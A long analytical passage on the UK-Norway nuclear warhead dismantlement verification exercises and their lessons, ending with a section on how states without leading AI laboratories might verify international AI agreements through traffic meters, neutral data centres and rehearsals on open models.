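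The inspectors' lack of information about the container undermined both the seals and the radiation detector they hoped to use. A seal across the lid does not secure the container if the base unscrews, and the inspectors could not rule this out without knowing how the container was built. The container's walls also absorb radiation, so their material and thickness affect the signal that reaches a detector. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the inspectors could not assess how well the seals and the detector would work or how a host might defeat them. The inspectors also knew too little about the room to rule out the host deceiving the detector, such as with a hidden radioactive source.

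Explosives and fire regulations set the limit of four inspectors. The limit split the team between buildings, which made it hard for the inspectors to communicate and coordinate, and the second visit took more time. An inspector who noticed something odd could not call over a colleague in another building.

The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the building and were unsure how it fitted into the dismantlement process. In 2012 the Initiative reported that they had completed their objectives, though with low confidence in the results. But in 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that the inspectors had not developed a suitable inspection strategy. Both accounts can be true, because the inspectors' formal task was only to "consider" a strategy. The later account is more informative, since a team returning to monitor a dismantlement would have had no workable plan.

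Norwegian participants nevertheless told Plant that the exercise was a real turning point, after which they accepted that the security and proliferation problems their British colleagues kept raising were genuine. Their reaction calls for some caution, because AWE had devised the security arrangements and the hosts were under orders to be unhelpful. The exercise showed that such rules can severely impede an inspection, but not that a British government would apply them all if it wanted the world to believe it.

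### Why 2009 and 2010 ended so differently

In 2009 the inspectors had reported high confidence in their chain of custody. The Initiative compares the two exercises and concludes that a host who volunteers help could make an inspection easier and raise confidence in it. This is plausible, but the planners had changed the hosts' attitude, the setting and the task together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

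The hosts' attitude clearly caused some of the damage. A friendlier host would have described the checkpoints the day before and explained that changing clothes counted towards the 75 minutes, without revealing any secrets. Other restrictions resulted from the exercise's greater realism and would have remained however friendly the hosts were. Even a helpful host must not give design information to a non-nuclear-weapon state or let more people into a room than the explosives rules allow. The Initiative accepts that security and safety would still significantly affect a cooperative inspection.

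The narrower task of the 2010 exercise may matter just as much, though the official comparison gives it little weight. The inspectors of June 2009 had a negotiated plan, extra minutes from the planners and several days to follow one object. In 2010 the Norwegians had one day of talks and a short visit to an unfamiliar building. The December 2008 visit is a fairer comparison, and it also left gaps, although the teams noticed them only later. The 2009 and 2010 verdicts were also about different things. In 2009 the inspectors had high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared steps, while in 2010 they had low confidence in the value of what they had learned on a preparatory visit.

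The planners did not repeat the visit with the same information but a different kind of host, so they could not measure the effect of attitude alone. The later exercises with students tried to control such factors.

### Secrets a host could choose to share

In their 2015 paper, Norway and the United Kingdom separate two kinds of classified information that can obstruct an inspection. Warhead design information could aid proliferation, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids a host from sharing it with a non-nuclear-weapon state, however friendly the two are. Details of a site's physical protection are secret because of how the host has chosen to guard the site, which it can change. For example, it could give inspectors a floor plan under an agreement that keeps it from the public, then adjust its security to compensate for the disclosure.

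By this test, the treaty did not require many of the refusals that hurt the Norwegians most. The building plans, the location of the store and the transport timetable concerned Torland's own security. The container is a mixed case, because its dimensions limit the possible size of the weapon inside. A willing host could lawfully have told the inspectors much of what they did not know.

Norway and the United Kingdom suggest a reciprocal exchange of information, which makes sense between two states with warheads because each would suffer if the other leaked. It suits Luvania and Torland less well, since Luvania had no weapons complex to describe in return and could offer little more than a promise to keep Torland's secrets. Norway and the United Kingdom also warn against releasing information that inspectors do not need, and say that all the parties must work out exactly what is necessary and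 why.

The 2010 inspectors struggled to say what they needed from one building because the scenario told them so little about the weapons enterprise around it. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors need a wide range of background information, including ordinary operational details such as emergency procedures, to judge whether what they see is normal.

They also drew practical lessons for hosts. A state can prepare general plans for managed access in advance but can complete them only with its treaty partner. Changing the working procedures of a weapons plant may take a long time because domestic regulators have to consent. Improvised visits are unlikely to be worth much because a cautious host will restrict them heavily. Non-nuclear-weapon states can also prepare by consulting the people who run their own explosives plants and nuclear sites, where many of the restrictions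 are similar.

### The London workshop of December 2011

A year after the exercise, Britain and Norway presented their work to delegates from twelve non-nuclear-weapon states at a three-day workshop in London. The United States also attended, as an expert on arms control verification. The delegates included treaty negotiators, inspectors and managers of sensitive sites. They were probably a sympathetic audience, since the organisers had invited only countries that had already shown interest.

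Delegates widely agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development. They were less united on who should inspect. The UK-Norway Initiative reports that "several states" thought a verification system could be internationally credible only if non-nuclear-weapon states took part, but its summary uses "many" instead of "several". By 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom were attributing the view to "some delegates". Delegates also recognised that active involvement in inspections would bring risks as well as benefits. They discussed whether a third party, such as a non-governmental organisation, should have a role, but reached no conclusion.

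The scope of inspection was another difficulty. Delegates suggested that inspectors would be more likely to reach sufficient confidence if they could check more of a weapon's life than its dismantlement. They also noted that a host's individual declarations would be easier to believe if it were open about its whole stockpile. This fits the Norwegians' experience in 2010, when they saw one building and could not connect it to anything else. But wider inspection and greater openness would require nuclear-weapon states to open more sites and release more information, and the hosts in that exercise had been reluctant to show even one room.

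Some delegates doubted how far the results would apply to other countries, because people with different cultures, personalities and experience might have produced different outcomes. Workshop participants thought the Norwegians' excellent English had contributed to the Initiative's success, and suggested a glossary of agreed terms. The dispute over the word "facility" had arisen between two friendly countries working in a common language, so negotiators who needed interpreters could expect more trouble.

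Delegates could influence the research but not join it. The Initiative said it would remain a collaboration between Britain and Norway and would advise others who started their own. It also promised to study confidence more closely, because the workshop had not settled how to define it, how to measure it or how much of it inspectors need.

### Trust without confidence, and confidence without trust

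Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo had noted the same gap in their 2010 report on the early exercises. The University of Oslo's *Capacity building and education in nuclear disarmament* quotes their conclusion that the human factor remained largely unexplored in arms control monitoring. Hassan Elbahtimy later moved to King's College London and joined the team that studied the human factor.

The King's researchers began by distinguishing confidence from trust, two words that people often use interchangeably. Norway and the United Kingdom define confidence as what you know to be true, a judgement based on evidence, and trust as what you believe to be true, a positive expectation about another party's motives and intentions towards you.

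A state can have trust without confidence. If Britain announced that it had dismantled a warhead but let no inspectors in, Norwegian officials might well believe their ally, but they could not check whether the statement was true. A state can also have confidence without trust. Plant notes that inspectors under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, used fairly crude radiation detectors, and only to confirm that no radiation source was present in a particular place. An American inspector could distrust the Russian government and still be confident from the detector reading that no source was there.

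The distinction also applies to the earlier example of three inspectors who drew different conclusions from the same plutonium test. Their starting beliefs reflected how much they trusted the host, and only the test could give them confidence.

Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in them for confidence in the process. This may have happened in 2009. In 2010, unhelpful hosts may instead have led the inspectors to discount the evidence more than the missing information justified.

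Familiarity can also produce real evidence, because an inspector who knows how a plant normally works can notice a departure from routine, which may be a sign of cheating. This helps only if the host provides consistent information over time and the inspectors look for explanations other than the host's declared one. Norway and the United Kingdom found that ambiguous or inconsistent information from a host tended to reduce inspectors' confidence.

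### Inspections with students

The University of Oslo and King's had already run a simplified version of the Initiative's scenario with students in June 2011, and planned two more simulations for the following summer. In 2013 the Initiative and King's began a new series of exercises for both research and training. Plant writes that the exercises used facilities associated with a research reactor at Kjeller. Six had taken place by April 2015, with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Reistad counted eight by November 2016.

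The organisers tried to remove the confusion that had spoiled the 2010 visit. They defined the treaty's aims, the inspection procedures and the rules of managed access in advance, so that badly written documents would not cause students to doubt the host's account. Students attended lectures, read background material and received a mission briefing.

In the King's team's scenario, inspectors visited a dismantlement facility where something had gone wrong. Sahling (2014), in *Seminar on disarmament in Oslo*, describes the version played by students from the University of Hamburg. An emergency had interrupted camera surveillance in a building that held nuclear weapon components, and the students had to establish that all the components were in place and that nobody had done anything illegal during the interruption. They made physical checks, negotiated for access and tried to reconstruct events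 by talking to the operators, who were played by British and Norwegian experts. A Scotland Yard detective and a former United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq gave lectures to prepare the students.

The break in surveillance made this a good setting for a study of trust. The students could count the components afterwards, but no later measurement could replace the missing footage. They had to decide whether to accept the operators' explanation, and their opinion of the operators could affect that decision.

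The researchers controlled technical information, which was meant to affect confidence, and human factors, which were meant to affect trust. They observed how each influenced the students' overall assessment. In a simple version of this design, two groups would receive the same records, one from a helpful host and the other from a curt one. If the groups reached different verdicts, the host's manner would be a likely cause. Norway and the United Kingdom do not say which factors the team changed from one exercise to the next.

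The team tracked the students' thinking through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and comments that participants made during the exercise. Those comments are especially useful because people who have reached a verdict may remember their earlier doubts as weaker than they were.

*Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) bases its findings on six simulations, which it calls "tightly controlled". With so few, it is hard to separate the causes of the results, particularly as the students came from countries with very different relations to Britain and Norway, and delegates in London had warned that culture could change the results. The research team was also not fully independent, because Keir Allen worked for AWE and Ole Reistad worked for the Norwegian institute that had helped to build the information barrier.

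### What the researchers found

Bowen, Elbahtimy, Christopher Hobbs and Matthew Moran published the results in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018). They found that trust plays a "subtle but powerful role" in verification, and argued that it would be "reductive, and even dangerous" to regard the process as purely technical. Brunts (2020) explains their reasoning in a review of the book. Secrecy prevents inspectors from seeing every step of a dismantlement. Evidence gives them confidence about the steps they can check, but they have to rely on trust for the rest, where their perceptions of the host have the most influence.

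The study produced qualitative data, and neither Brunts's review nor the abstract by Allen and colleagues gives the number of students, the spread of their verdicts or the size of any effect. *Trust and the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Elbahtimy, Bowen and Moran, 2017) mentions extensive empirical research over two years, but its abstract has no figures either. The study supports the claim that trust matters but does not show how much. Without figures, "subtle but powerful" could mean that a friendly host changed the wording of a report or reversed its conclusion.

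The King's study's view of trust also seems to conflict with that of the two governments that supported it. Norway and the United Kingdom hold that a verification system must be able to produce high confidence whatever the level of trust between the parties. The King's researchers found that people rely on trust wherever the evidence runs out. Both may be right, since the governments were describing what a treaty should achieve and the researchers were describing how people behave. But if inspectors always use trust to fill gaps in the evidence, they can meet the governments' standard only when those gaps are too small to change the verdict, and the gaps in the 2010 exercise were much larger than that.

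Inspectors could distinguish in their reports between what they checked and what they took on trust. In the students' case, a team could state that it had found every component in its place, and separately that it accepted the operators' account of the blackout without being able to check it. Another government could then accept the finding about the components and form its own opinion of the operators.

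Students may have been readier than professional inspectors to accept such an account, because they were facing experts from the countries that had organised the exercise and their own governments had nothing at stake. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial relationships and possible deception need further study. Brunts expects human factors to matter far more between adversaries. That seems likely, but they may reduce trust in that setting rather than increase it. A distrustful inspector could treat every covered object as a sign of cheating, and an honest host legally barred from lifting the cover could not prove otherwise.

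## What the Initiative added to the wider British programme

In November 2011, an American team monitored the dismantlement of a mock warhead at Burghfield, the AWE plant that assembles and takes apart British warheads. Eleven months earlier, the Norwegian inspectors had left AWE without a workable plan. They had seen only a closed container, but the 2011 exercise used a close copy of a nuclear device, with simulated explosives and real fissile material (the plutonium or uranium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction).

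Britain's work with the United States had begun in 2000 and was much larger than its work with Norway. The British and US governments described the first 15 years in a joint report issued by the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Their 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified warhead information, so they could try unproven methods on real weapons. If a method failed to hide classified information, only people already allowed to know it would see it.

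### Measurements on real warheads

The first joint measurements of complete warheads and their components took place at AWE in April 2001. Britain was dismantling warheads at the time, so the teams could try their instruments at several stages of the work. Plant deduces that the warheads were of the Chevaline type and points out that the Americans gained a rare chance to test detectors on a warhead from outside their own arsenal.

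A 2005 campaign at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, called Rocky Ridge, tested whether measurements could lead to the right conclusions about an object. The teams measured a series of American objects without knowing what they were. They then received statements of the kind a host might make about each object, and agreed whether the readings supported the statement, contradicted it or left the question open. They learned what the objects were only afterwards. No single technique confirmed all the declared attributes, though each confirmed some. NNSA reports that a combination of techniques could be very robust, especially with methods that fire radiation at the object, but that these might also release classified information.

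The same report divides the task of confirming a dismantlement into five measurements. A container holding both fissile material and explosive goes in, and two come out, one with the fissile material and one with the explosive. Inspectors would make four of the measurements by checking each of these two containers for what should be inside and for what should not. The fifth would confirm that all the fissile material is in its proper container. Inspectors can do this indirectly by searching everywhere else, as they did at Kjeller, but they have to define and measure "everywhere". A direct measurement would avoid the search, but the technology was not fully developed in 2015.

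The Americans also brought instruments that use templates. Such an instrument records one object's radiation pattern and checks whether later objects match it. The designers of an early version assumed that inspectors could take the first template from a weapon known to be genuine, such as one deployed on a missile, and encrypt it with two keys so that neither side could read or alter it alone. Using a deployed weapon would ease the initialization problem, because inspectors would compare each object with a weapon the host relied on for its defence, but it would require access to that weapon.

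### Inspections inside working plants

Britain and the United States also rehearsed inspections at their own weapons plants. In a 2002 exercise at Burghfield, Americans played the visitors, and the British hosts let them talk to specially briefed staff. In a 2006 exercise at Pantex, the American dismantlement plant in Texas, the hosts prepared scripted answers, and the British visitors at first wondered whether they were meeting real employees. Their confidence improved as the hosts answered more questions.

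The teams spent 18 months preparing for the 2011 exercise, playing two nuclear-armed countries negotiating reductions. At Burghfield they set up a "room within a room", a controlled boundary around the disassembly work. It had real cameras, unlike the ones at Kjeller, along with seals, panels that show tampering, and radiation detectors at the exits.

Although the Americans and British were free to discuss warhead designs with each other, they ran into problems that Britain and Norway also faced. The host's need to certify equipment conflicted with the inspectors' need to authenticate it. The exercise also showed that one instrument's test for a minimum mass of plutonium depended heavily on assumptions about the object being measured. The teams measured the mock-up again in 2013 to investigate, but they had not fully solved the problem. The British-Norwegian barrier had no mass test.

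### The price of including Norway

Plant finds that the first three years of British-Norwegian work achieved little compared with what Britain and the United States did in the same period. The gap gives a rough idea of how much including a non-nuclear-weapon state limits progress, but it exaggerates the effect. The collaboration with the United States had a head start of about seven years, involved several US weapons laboratories and drew on research going back to 1963. The United States would have been the stronger technical partner even if the Non-Proliferation Treaty had let Norway see everything.

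Norway could help to test the information barrier on plutonium, but it could not take part in a test like Rocky Ridge, where the organisers reveal at the end what the objects are. This is a serious loss because the conclusion of Field Test 34, an American exercise in 1967, was that inspectors would almost certainly need some design information to be confident that they were watching a genuine dismantlement.

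Leaving out non-nuclear-weapon states also has a drawback, because results obtained between close nuclear allies may not apply to anyone else. After the 2006 visit to Pantex, the participants concluded that inspectors could not have had the same access at the unclassified level. In a 2008 exercise at Burghfield, the teams had no working information barrier, so a Livermore physicist performed its functions by hand. Britain and Norway had to build the device because this shortcut only works between countries that may see each other's data.

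Britain and Norway designed their equipment together from the start, and may have been ahead of the larger British-American programme in doing so. At a 2014 workshop, British and American experts discussed joint development at length as a way for both sides to trust the same equipment, and saw a chance to apply the lessons to a radiation monitor for doorways. It is unclear whether they took the idea from the work with Norway.

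NNSA concludes from the American work that nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states could cooperate on verification, although it would be "exceptionally challenging". The British-Norwegian exercises are more direct evidence that they could, because a non-nuclear-weapon state took part.

### LETTERPRESS, October 2017

In 2015 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States began meeting as a group they later named the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. After two years of planning, they held LETTERPRESS, a two-week exercise at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in eastern England. According to Plant, the United States had never before worked with non-nuclear-weapon states on verification research.

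Sweden's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) describes the scenario, in which inspectors followed warheads from their removal from deployment, through storage and transport, to their delivery for dismantlement. They also checked whether the host had declared everything at the site, and monitored warheads that were staying in service so they could compare them with those due for dismantlement.

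This scenario addressed a weakness in the earlier exercises. In 2009 inspectors had complained that custody began too late, and in 2010 the hosts had hidden the store the bomb came from. An inspector who can compare a retiring warhead with those still in service has some evidence of what the retiring one is. If the readings differ, the host has to explain why. Plant adds a political reason for choosing this scenario, which is that negotiators might need to monitor the withdrawal of warheads fairly soon, whereas monitored dismantlement would probably come late in disarmament.

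The exercise was also more realistic than those with the Odin. The organisers used casings and containers from the retired WE177 bomb, realistic handling procedures, and buildings once used for nuclear weapons. The objects contained no information that could aid proliferation. A senior Swedish participant told Plant that the two weeks had been the most instructive of their life.

The Quad partners published little about the LETTERPRESS simulation. In April 2018 Sweden said that they were preparing an evaluation report, but in 2019 Plant found only general briefings and no detailed public report like those on the Norwegian exercises. At least one journal paper, *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019), covers the aims, site, technologies and lessons. It presents the multinational inspection as a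 success within the simulation, with contributions from both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. This is an insiders' assessment, as one of the authors worked for AWE.

Plant also noticed that the partners had lowered their ambitions. In 2016 Britain said the group would produce a model verification protocol, but by 2018 the promised output was model verification strategies. Plant suspects that Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the weaker wording, but concedes that strategies may be more realistic. A protocol resembles treaty text, so it would have come closer to showing what the two governments might accept.

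ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) described LETTERPRESS as one of many exercises the partnership had planned. Plant doubted that the British budget would cover a repeat. According to a 2021 paper quoted in Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023), the four countries planned to study strategies and technologies separately until 2022 and then combine the results, "possibly including an exercise". The report's 2024 edition still cited that plan.

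### Plant's case against the programme

In a 2007 speech Margaret Beckett, then Foreign Secretary, said she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory". In a 2019 paper, Plant asked whether Britain had become one, or only a laboratory for the diplomacy of disarmament. Plant knew the work firsthand, having presented the British-Norwegian barrier to other governments with Høibråten in 2016.

The first complaint is that Britain spent too little. Plant estimates that the whole verification programme, including the American work, cost £2–3 million a year, and puts this at less than 0.01 per cent of government spending on nuclear weapons. That percentage is too low, because Plant also puts weapons spending at a little over £40 billion across ten years, or about £4 billion a year. The research therefore cost between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent of weapons spending, which is still a tiny share. Plant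 seems to have divided one year of research spending by ten years of weapons spending. The United States gave about $5 million a year to university research on the subject alone, while Britain paid for academic work only through subcontracts from AWE. The British programme also appears to have left out the military unit that carries out the country's existing arms control commitments.

Plant's second complaint is that for most of its history the programme served disarmament diplomacy more than technical progress. By 2019 Britain had reduced its arsenal close to the minimum it thought it needed to get past Moscow's missile defences. If Britain was unwilling to cut further, research was a way to show other NPT members that it still took its disarmament duty seriously.

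Third, Britain was not preparing for any particular treaty. The only nuclear arms control agreement it had joined was the ban on nuclear tests, and nobody had verified the reductions in its own arsenal. Plant describes a government that was happy to discuss monitored dismantlement, which was unlikely to happen soon, but was less comfortable when LETTERPRESS came closer to a real commitment. Plant wanted Britain to say which future agreements its research was meant to serve, and to plan for inspectors when designing new weapons facilities. In 2009 ministers had promised only to consider how a new warhead assembly plant "might help to facilitate" verification.

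The European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* records stronger objections from other critics: that verification research distracts from disarmament itself, and that detailed work makes sense only once states have agreed on a disarmament treaty.

### How far the criticism holds

The complaints about money and treaties are sound, despite the mistake in the percentage given for the first. The complaint about diplomacy is harder to judge because, as Plant acknowledges, Britain kept much of the programme quiet. It did not reveal the American collaboration for years, gave the Swedish one no publicity and said very little about a technical exchange with China. A government seeking only praise would have publicised all three. The criticism fits the Norwegian work better, since Britain presented it at NPT conferences. But that work was also the part Britain could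 discuss most easily, having kept it free of warhead secrets from the start.

Plant also makes the strongest argument in the Initiative's favour. Both countries came under scrutiny at the start, but a decade later many people regarded cooperation between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear-armed states as unremarkable and even essential. Plant counts this change as the Initiative's success, and says its early value lay more in the two countries working together than in what they produced.

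Attitudes have changed. Germany and France, another nuclear-weapon state, held their own dismantlement exercises in 2019 and 2022. It is less certain how much of the change Britain and Norway caused. A US Department of Energy official traced the later International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification to a project that ended in 2014, run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Norway did take its experience there, as Grant reports in an article for the same non-profit. The UK-Norway Initiative's link to LETTERPRESS is firmer, since the four governments said that LETTERPRESS built on both the Initiative and the British-American exercises.

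Of the contributions claimed for the Initiative, publication has the best evidence. In 2016 the barrier project put its design documents, computer code, performance data and software studies on a public website. This allowed Syed and colleagues to look for errors in the method, which outsiders could not have done with the classified British-American data. However, Plant adds that the barrier did not become central to later research.

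The European Leadership Network answers the charge that the research is a distraction by arguing that states that rely on nuclear weapons will keep disarming only if they can verify that others are disarming too. PIR Center (2020), a Russian institute, reports that participants think such projects preserve cooperation while there are no real disarmament talks. Neither argument shows that research will lead to talks. But the research could be a distraction only if Britain had been ready to do more without it, and Plant's account of the Labour government suggests that it was not.

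### From joint research to joint statements

Little seems to have happened under the Initiative's name for some years. The barrier project ended in 2016, and by 2019 Plant expected Britain and Norway to continue their work through the four-country partnership. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists a paper by the partnership and separate British and Norwegian papers on verification, but none has the Initiative in its title.

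The two countries still work together on irreversibility, the principle that a state should not easily be able to rebuild weapons it has given up. Their 2021 paper, *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty*, set out recommendations. In 2023, only Austria and Mexico joined them in a statement on the subject, published in the UK government's *First Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*. By 2025, 30 states supported Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, and at the 2026 review conference Norway spoke for 39 states, of which Britain was the only one with nuclear weapons.

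The 2026 statement describes irreversibility as a range of legal, political, economic and technical measures that make rebuilding as difficult as possible, but states that "nothing is ever truly irreversible". It calls for more discussion, informed by academic research. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, also lists a working paper on the principle of irreversibility, submitted by several states on 21 May. A nuclear-weapon state can support this work more easily than an inspection exercise, because the state does not have to open a building or show anyone a container.

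Verification stayed on the NPT Review Conference's agenda. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* reports that the fourth draft of the outcome document kept its reference to verification but lost some stronger language on disarmament. At a meeting organised by British Pugwash (2026), which campaigns on nuclear risks, the British ambassador listed verification among Britain's aims and said Britain had been ready to support the final draft. Norway (2026) told the conference that bilateral arms control had expired and that states must find ways to make progress "also when trust is absent".

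British weapons policy had meanwhile moved away from disarmament. When Plant wrote in 2019, Britain planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but Plant warned that it might later decide it needed a higher minimum. In March 2021 the government's Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy raised the ceiling to 260 and ended publication of operational warhead numbers. Britain has since decided to join NATO's nuclear sharing mission, as British Pugwash's *Summary of Meeting, 24 March* notes. These decisions don't prevent Britain from studying verification, but they make Plant's doubts about a treaty more persuasive than they were in 2019.

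Norway has moved closer to nuclear deterrence as well. On 7 June 2026, Taiwan's national news agency CNA reported in *歐洲防衛自主 挪威簽協議加入法國核嚇阻倡議* (2026) that Norway had joined a French-led nuclear deterrence initiative. In the accompanying Narvik agreement, France and Norway promised each other military help if needed. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that Norway would still allow no nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime, but that Europe had to take more responsibility for its own security. As foreign minister in 2010, he had argued against leaving disarmament to the nuclear-weapon states. The Brussels Times' *Denmark and France announce nuclear deterrence pact* (2026) reports similar French agreements with Denmark and the Netherlands in December, and closer cooperation between France and Britain.

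Norway is still a non-nuclear-weapon state, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty places the same limits as before on what Britain may show it. Heireng and Enger had already questioned Norway's credibility as an independent inspector in 2010. That credibility is now more doubtful because Norway also takes part in the deterrence plans of Britain's closest European nuclear partner, which gives sceptical governments another reason to want inspectors from other countries at Burghfield.

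## What states without leading AI laboratories could take from it

Suppose several governments agree that no company may release a highly capable AI model until it has passed tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A few of these governments host the leading laboratories and the largest data centres, and the others want to check that the laboratories obey the rule. The laboratories will not reveal their training methods or hand over a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips could use to run the model, so the other governments are in roughly the same position as Norway in 2007.

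No treaty, however, restricts the sharing of AI secrets as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the sharing of weapon secrets. A host government that keeps inspectors away from a model does so by choice, as Torland did when it withheld its floor plans in 2010. But an inspecting government that obtained a laboratory's weights would have a working model and would have breached no comparable treaty, whereas someone who obtains warhead drawings still needs plutonium. AI hosts may therefore be as guarded as the British were in 2010, although the law allows them to share more.

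### The roles on offer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors need to know that the host has truthfully declared how it used its chips, that the declared models and data comply with the rules, that the declared data centres are not also doing undeclared work, and that no data centres are hidden. A cheat will target the easiest check to beat, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. The British-Norwegian exercises covered something like the first three checks for a single bomb, but not the fourth, since nobody looked for undeclared warheads.

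Baker and colleagues find six largely independent ways to carry out the checks on work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors for quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

Few countries have intelligence services that could find a hidden data centre in China or the United States. Baker and colleagues suggest that the others could rely on these two rivals to monitor each other, because each has an interest in catching the other. Heireng and Enger objected to a stronger form of this arrangement, in which most of the world trusts the countries that own the arsenals. Rivalry makes it unlikely that one would cover for the other, but it protects third countries only against violations that a rival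 objects to. If both powers came to tolerate the same dangerous practice, neither would have a reason to report it.

Much of the research starts from the United States and China. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that readers think of verification as the question of how the American and Chinese governments would check a bilateral agreement. They point out that keeping AI chips in few countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments that have to take part. It would also leave governments elsewhere with less hardware to practise on and less to bargain with. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, leaves to future work the question of how to balance global representation with the interests of leading AI nations.

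*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), sets out the most developed role for a third country. They propose that it host a neutral data centre, which the inspected and inspecting parties would both guard and monitor. The inspected party would bring the true records of its computing there, agreed tests would run on them, and only the results would leave. Either party could stop anything from entering or leaving, and might reserve the right to wipe the machines in an emergency. They favour a country that is not strongly aligned with either party. They doubt that this country would gain much power over the two parties, and suggest building several centres in different countries so that no single government could threaten to shut the system down. They write that construction could plausibly start immediately, but that some of the security problems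 have no publicly known solution.

This role is useful, but the neutral country would be providing a building and would not necessarily learn enough to judge the laboratories for itself, as Norway wanted to do with warheads. Norway would also be an awkward choice for an agreement between the United States and China, because it belongs to NATO.

Baker and colleagues mention a more active role, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to interview laboratory staff. They expect hosts to trust a third party's good faith more readily than a rival's, but warn that such inspectors may take longer to organise and will lack the great powers' intelligence capabilities.

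These authors draw on nuclear precedents other than the UK–Norway Initiative. Harack and colleagues cite American and Soviet teams as a precedent for developing equipment jointly. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet and American-Russian arms limits, and test bans. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods one by one. Applying British-Norwegian practices to AI, as the rest of this section does, is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of work.

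### A traffic meter that both sides build

The British-Norwegian information barrier checked only whether a ratio of plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold. An AI counterpart could check only whether the data traffic leaving a group of chips has stayed too low for the group to take part in a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart describe a physical limit that such a device could rely on. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. Training a large model is split across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights, called gradients. When a finished model answers users, little more than text has to go in and out. A group with a slow outside connection can therefore serve users but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment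 but not to the host's code.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the difference. If a model has 100 billion weights and the chips send two bytes of correction for each, one full exchange of gradients is 200 gigabytes. If a thousand users each receive 50 short pieces of text a second, at four bytes apiece, the total is 200 kilobytes a second. At that rate, one exchange of gradients would take more than 11 days, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. Developers can narrow the gap by compressing gradients or exchanging them less often, and the two sides would have to allow for that when setting the threshold.

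Engineers from both countries could design a meter that sits on the outside connection of each group and shows green or red. Equipment certification should be easier than it was for the plutonium barrier, because the meter only has to count traffic without reading it, while the barrier had to record a full spectrum before it could hide anything. Equipment authentication would remain difficult. A host could run a second cable around the meter or connect two groups directly.

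For devices of this kind, Baker and colleagues recommend precautions that the British and Norwegian engineers would recognise. Both sides would agree on one simple, published design, and the host would scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The inspecting party would rely on suppliers it trusts and on enclosures that show tampering. Baker and colleagues mention joint development only as a possibility. Harack and colleagues give it more weight, and add that fully open development would let third countries, companies and the public look for faults, perhaps for prize money. They also note that such devices do not need the most advanced chips, so the parties could make them together in older factories. That would help countries that have an electronics industry but no leading AI laboratory.

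Random selection works better here than it did for warheads. One rigged instrument is enough to deceive an inspector about a warhead, but a large training run uses thousands of chips, so hiding it would require rigging many meters. A data centre with 100,000 chips and one meter for every 128 would have about 780 meters. To hide a run on 5,000 chips, the host would have to rig about 39 of them. Inspectors who removed 60 meters at random and took them apart would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one rigged meter, provided that they could recognise the alteration.

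Engineers in states without leading AI laboratories could learn much of what they need by training a model themselves and measuring the network traffic, whereas the Norwegian engineers had no access to real warheads.

The greater difficulty is that AI training methods keep changing, whereas plutonium emits the same gamma rays every year. Programmers keep finding ways to train models across slower connections, so a threshold that was safe when the parties signed could be too high two years later. A meter that only counts traffic should stay useful for longer than one that tries to recognise particular programs. Even so, the parties would need a procedure for revising the threshold, and both sides would have to approve the device again after every software change.

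Baker and colleagues accept that better chips and algorithms will make violations steadily easier. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences, and do not expect it to maintain a fixed limit indefinitely. If they are right, a device that takes as long to develop as the plutonium barrier did would arrive too late. Harack and colleagues think that equipment separate from the chips might take as little as several months of focused work. This seems optimistic for equipment that two governments that distrust each other must both approve, given how elaborate Britain and Norway found that process.

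### Practising on an open model

A small model with public code, data and weights could be a better surrogate for a secret model than the cobalt source at Kjeller was for a warhead's nuclear material, because it is the same kind of object. Some developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, so a team that wants to rehearse checks on training may have to train its own model.

In one possible exercise, the hosts declare that they are training a small language model on a specified collection of text. The rules forbid one harmless subject, say cookery, which stands in for dangerous biology. During training, the hosts save copies of the weights at regular intervals and record the data used between them. The inspectors then choose a few intervals at random. For each, they load the earlier copy onto chips they trust, repeat the declared steps, and check whether the result matches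 the later copy.

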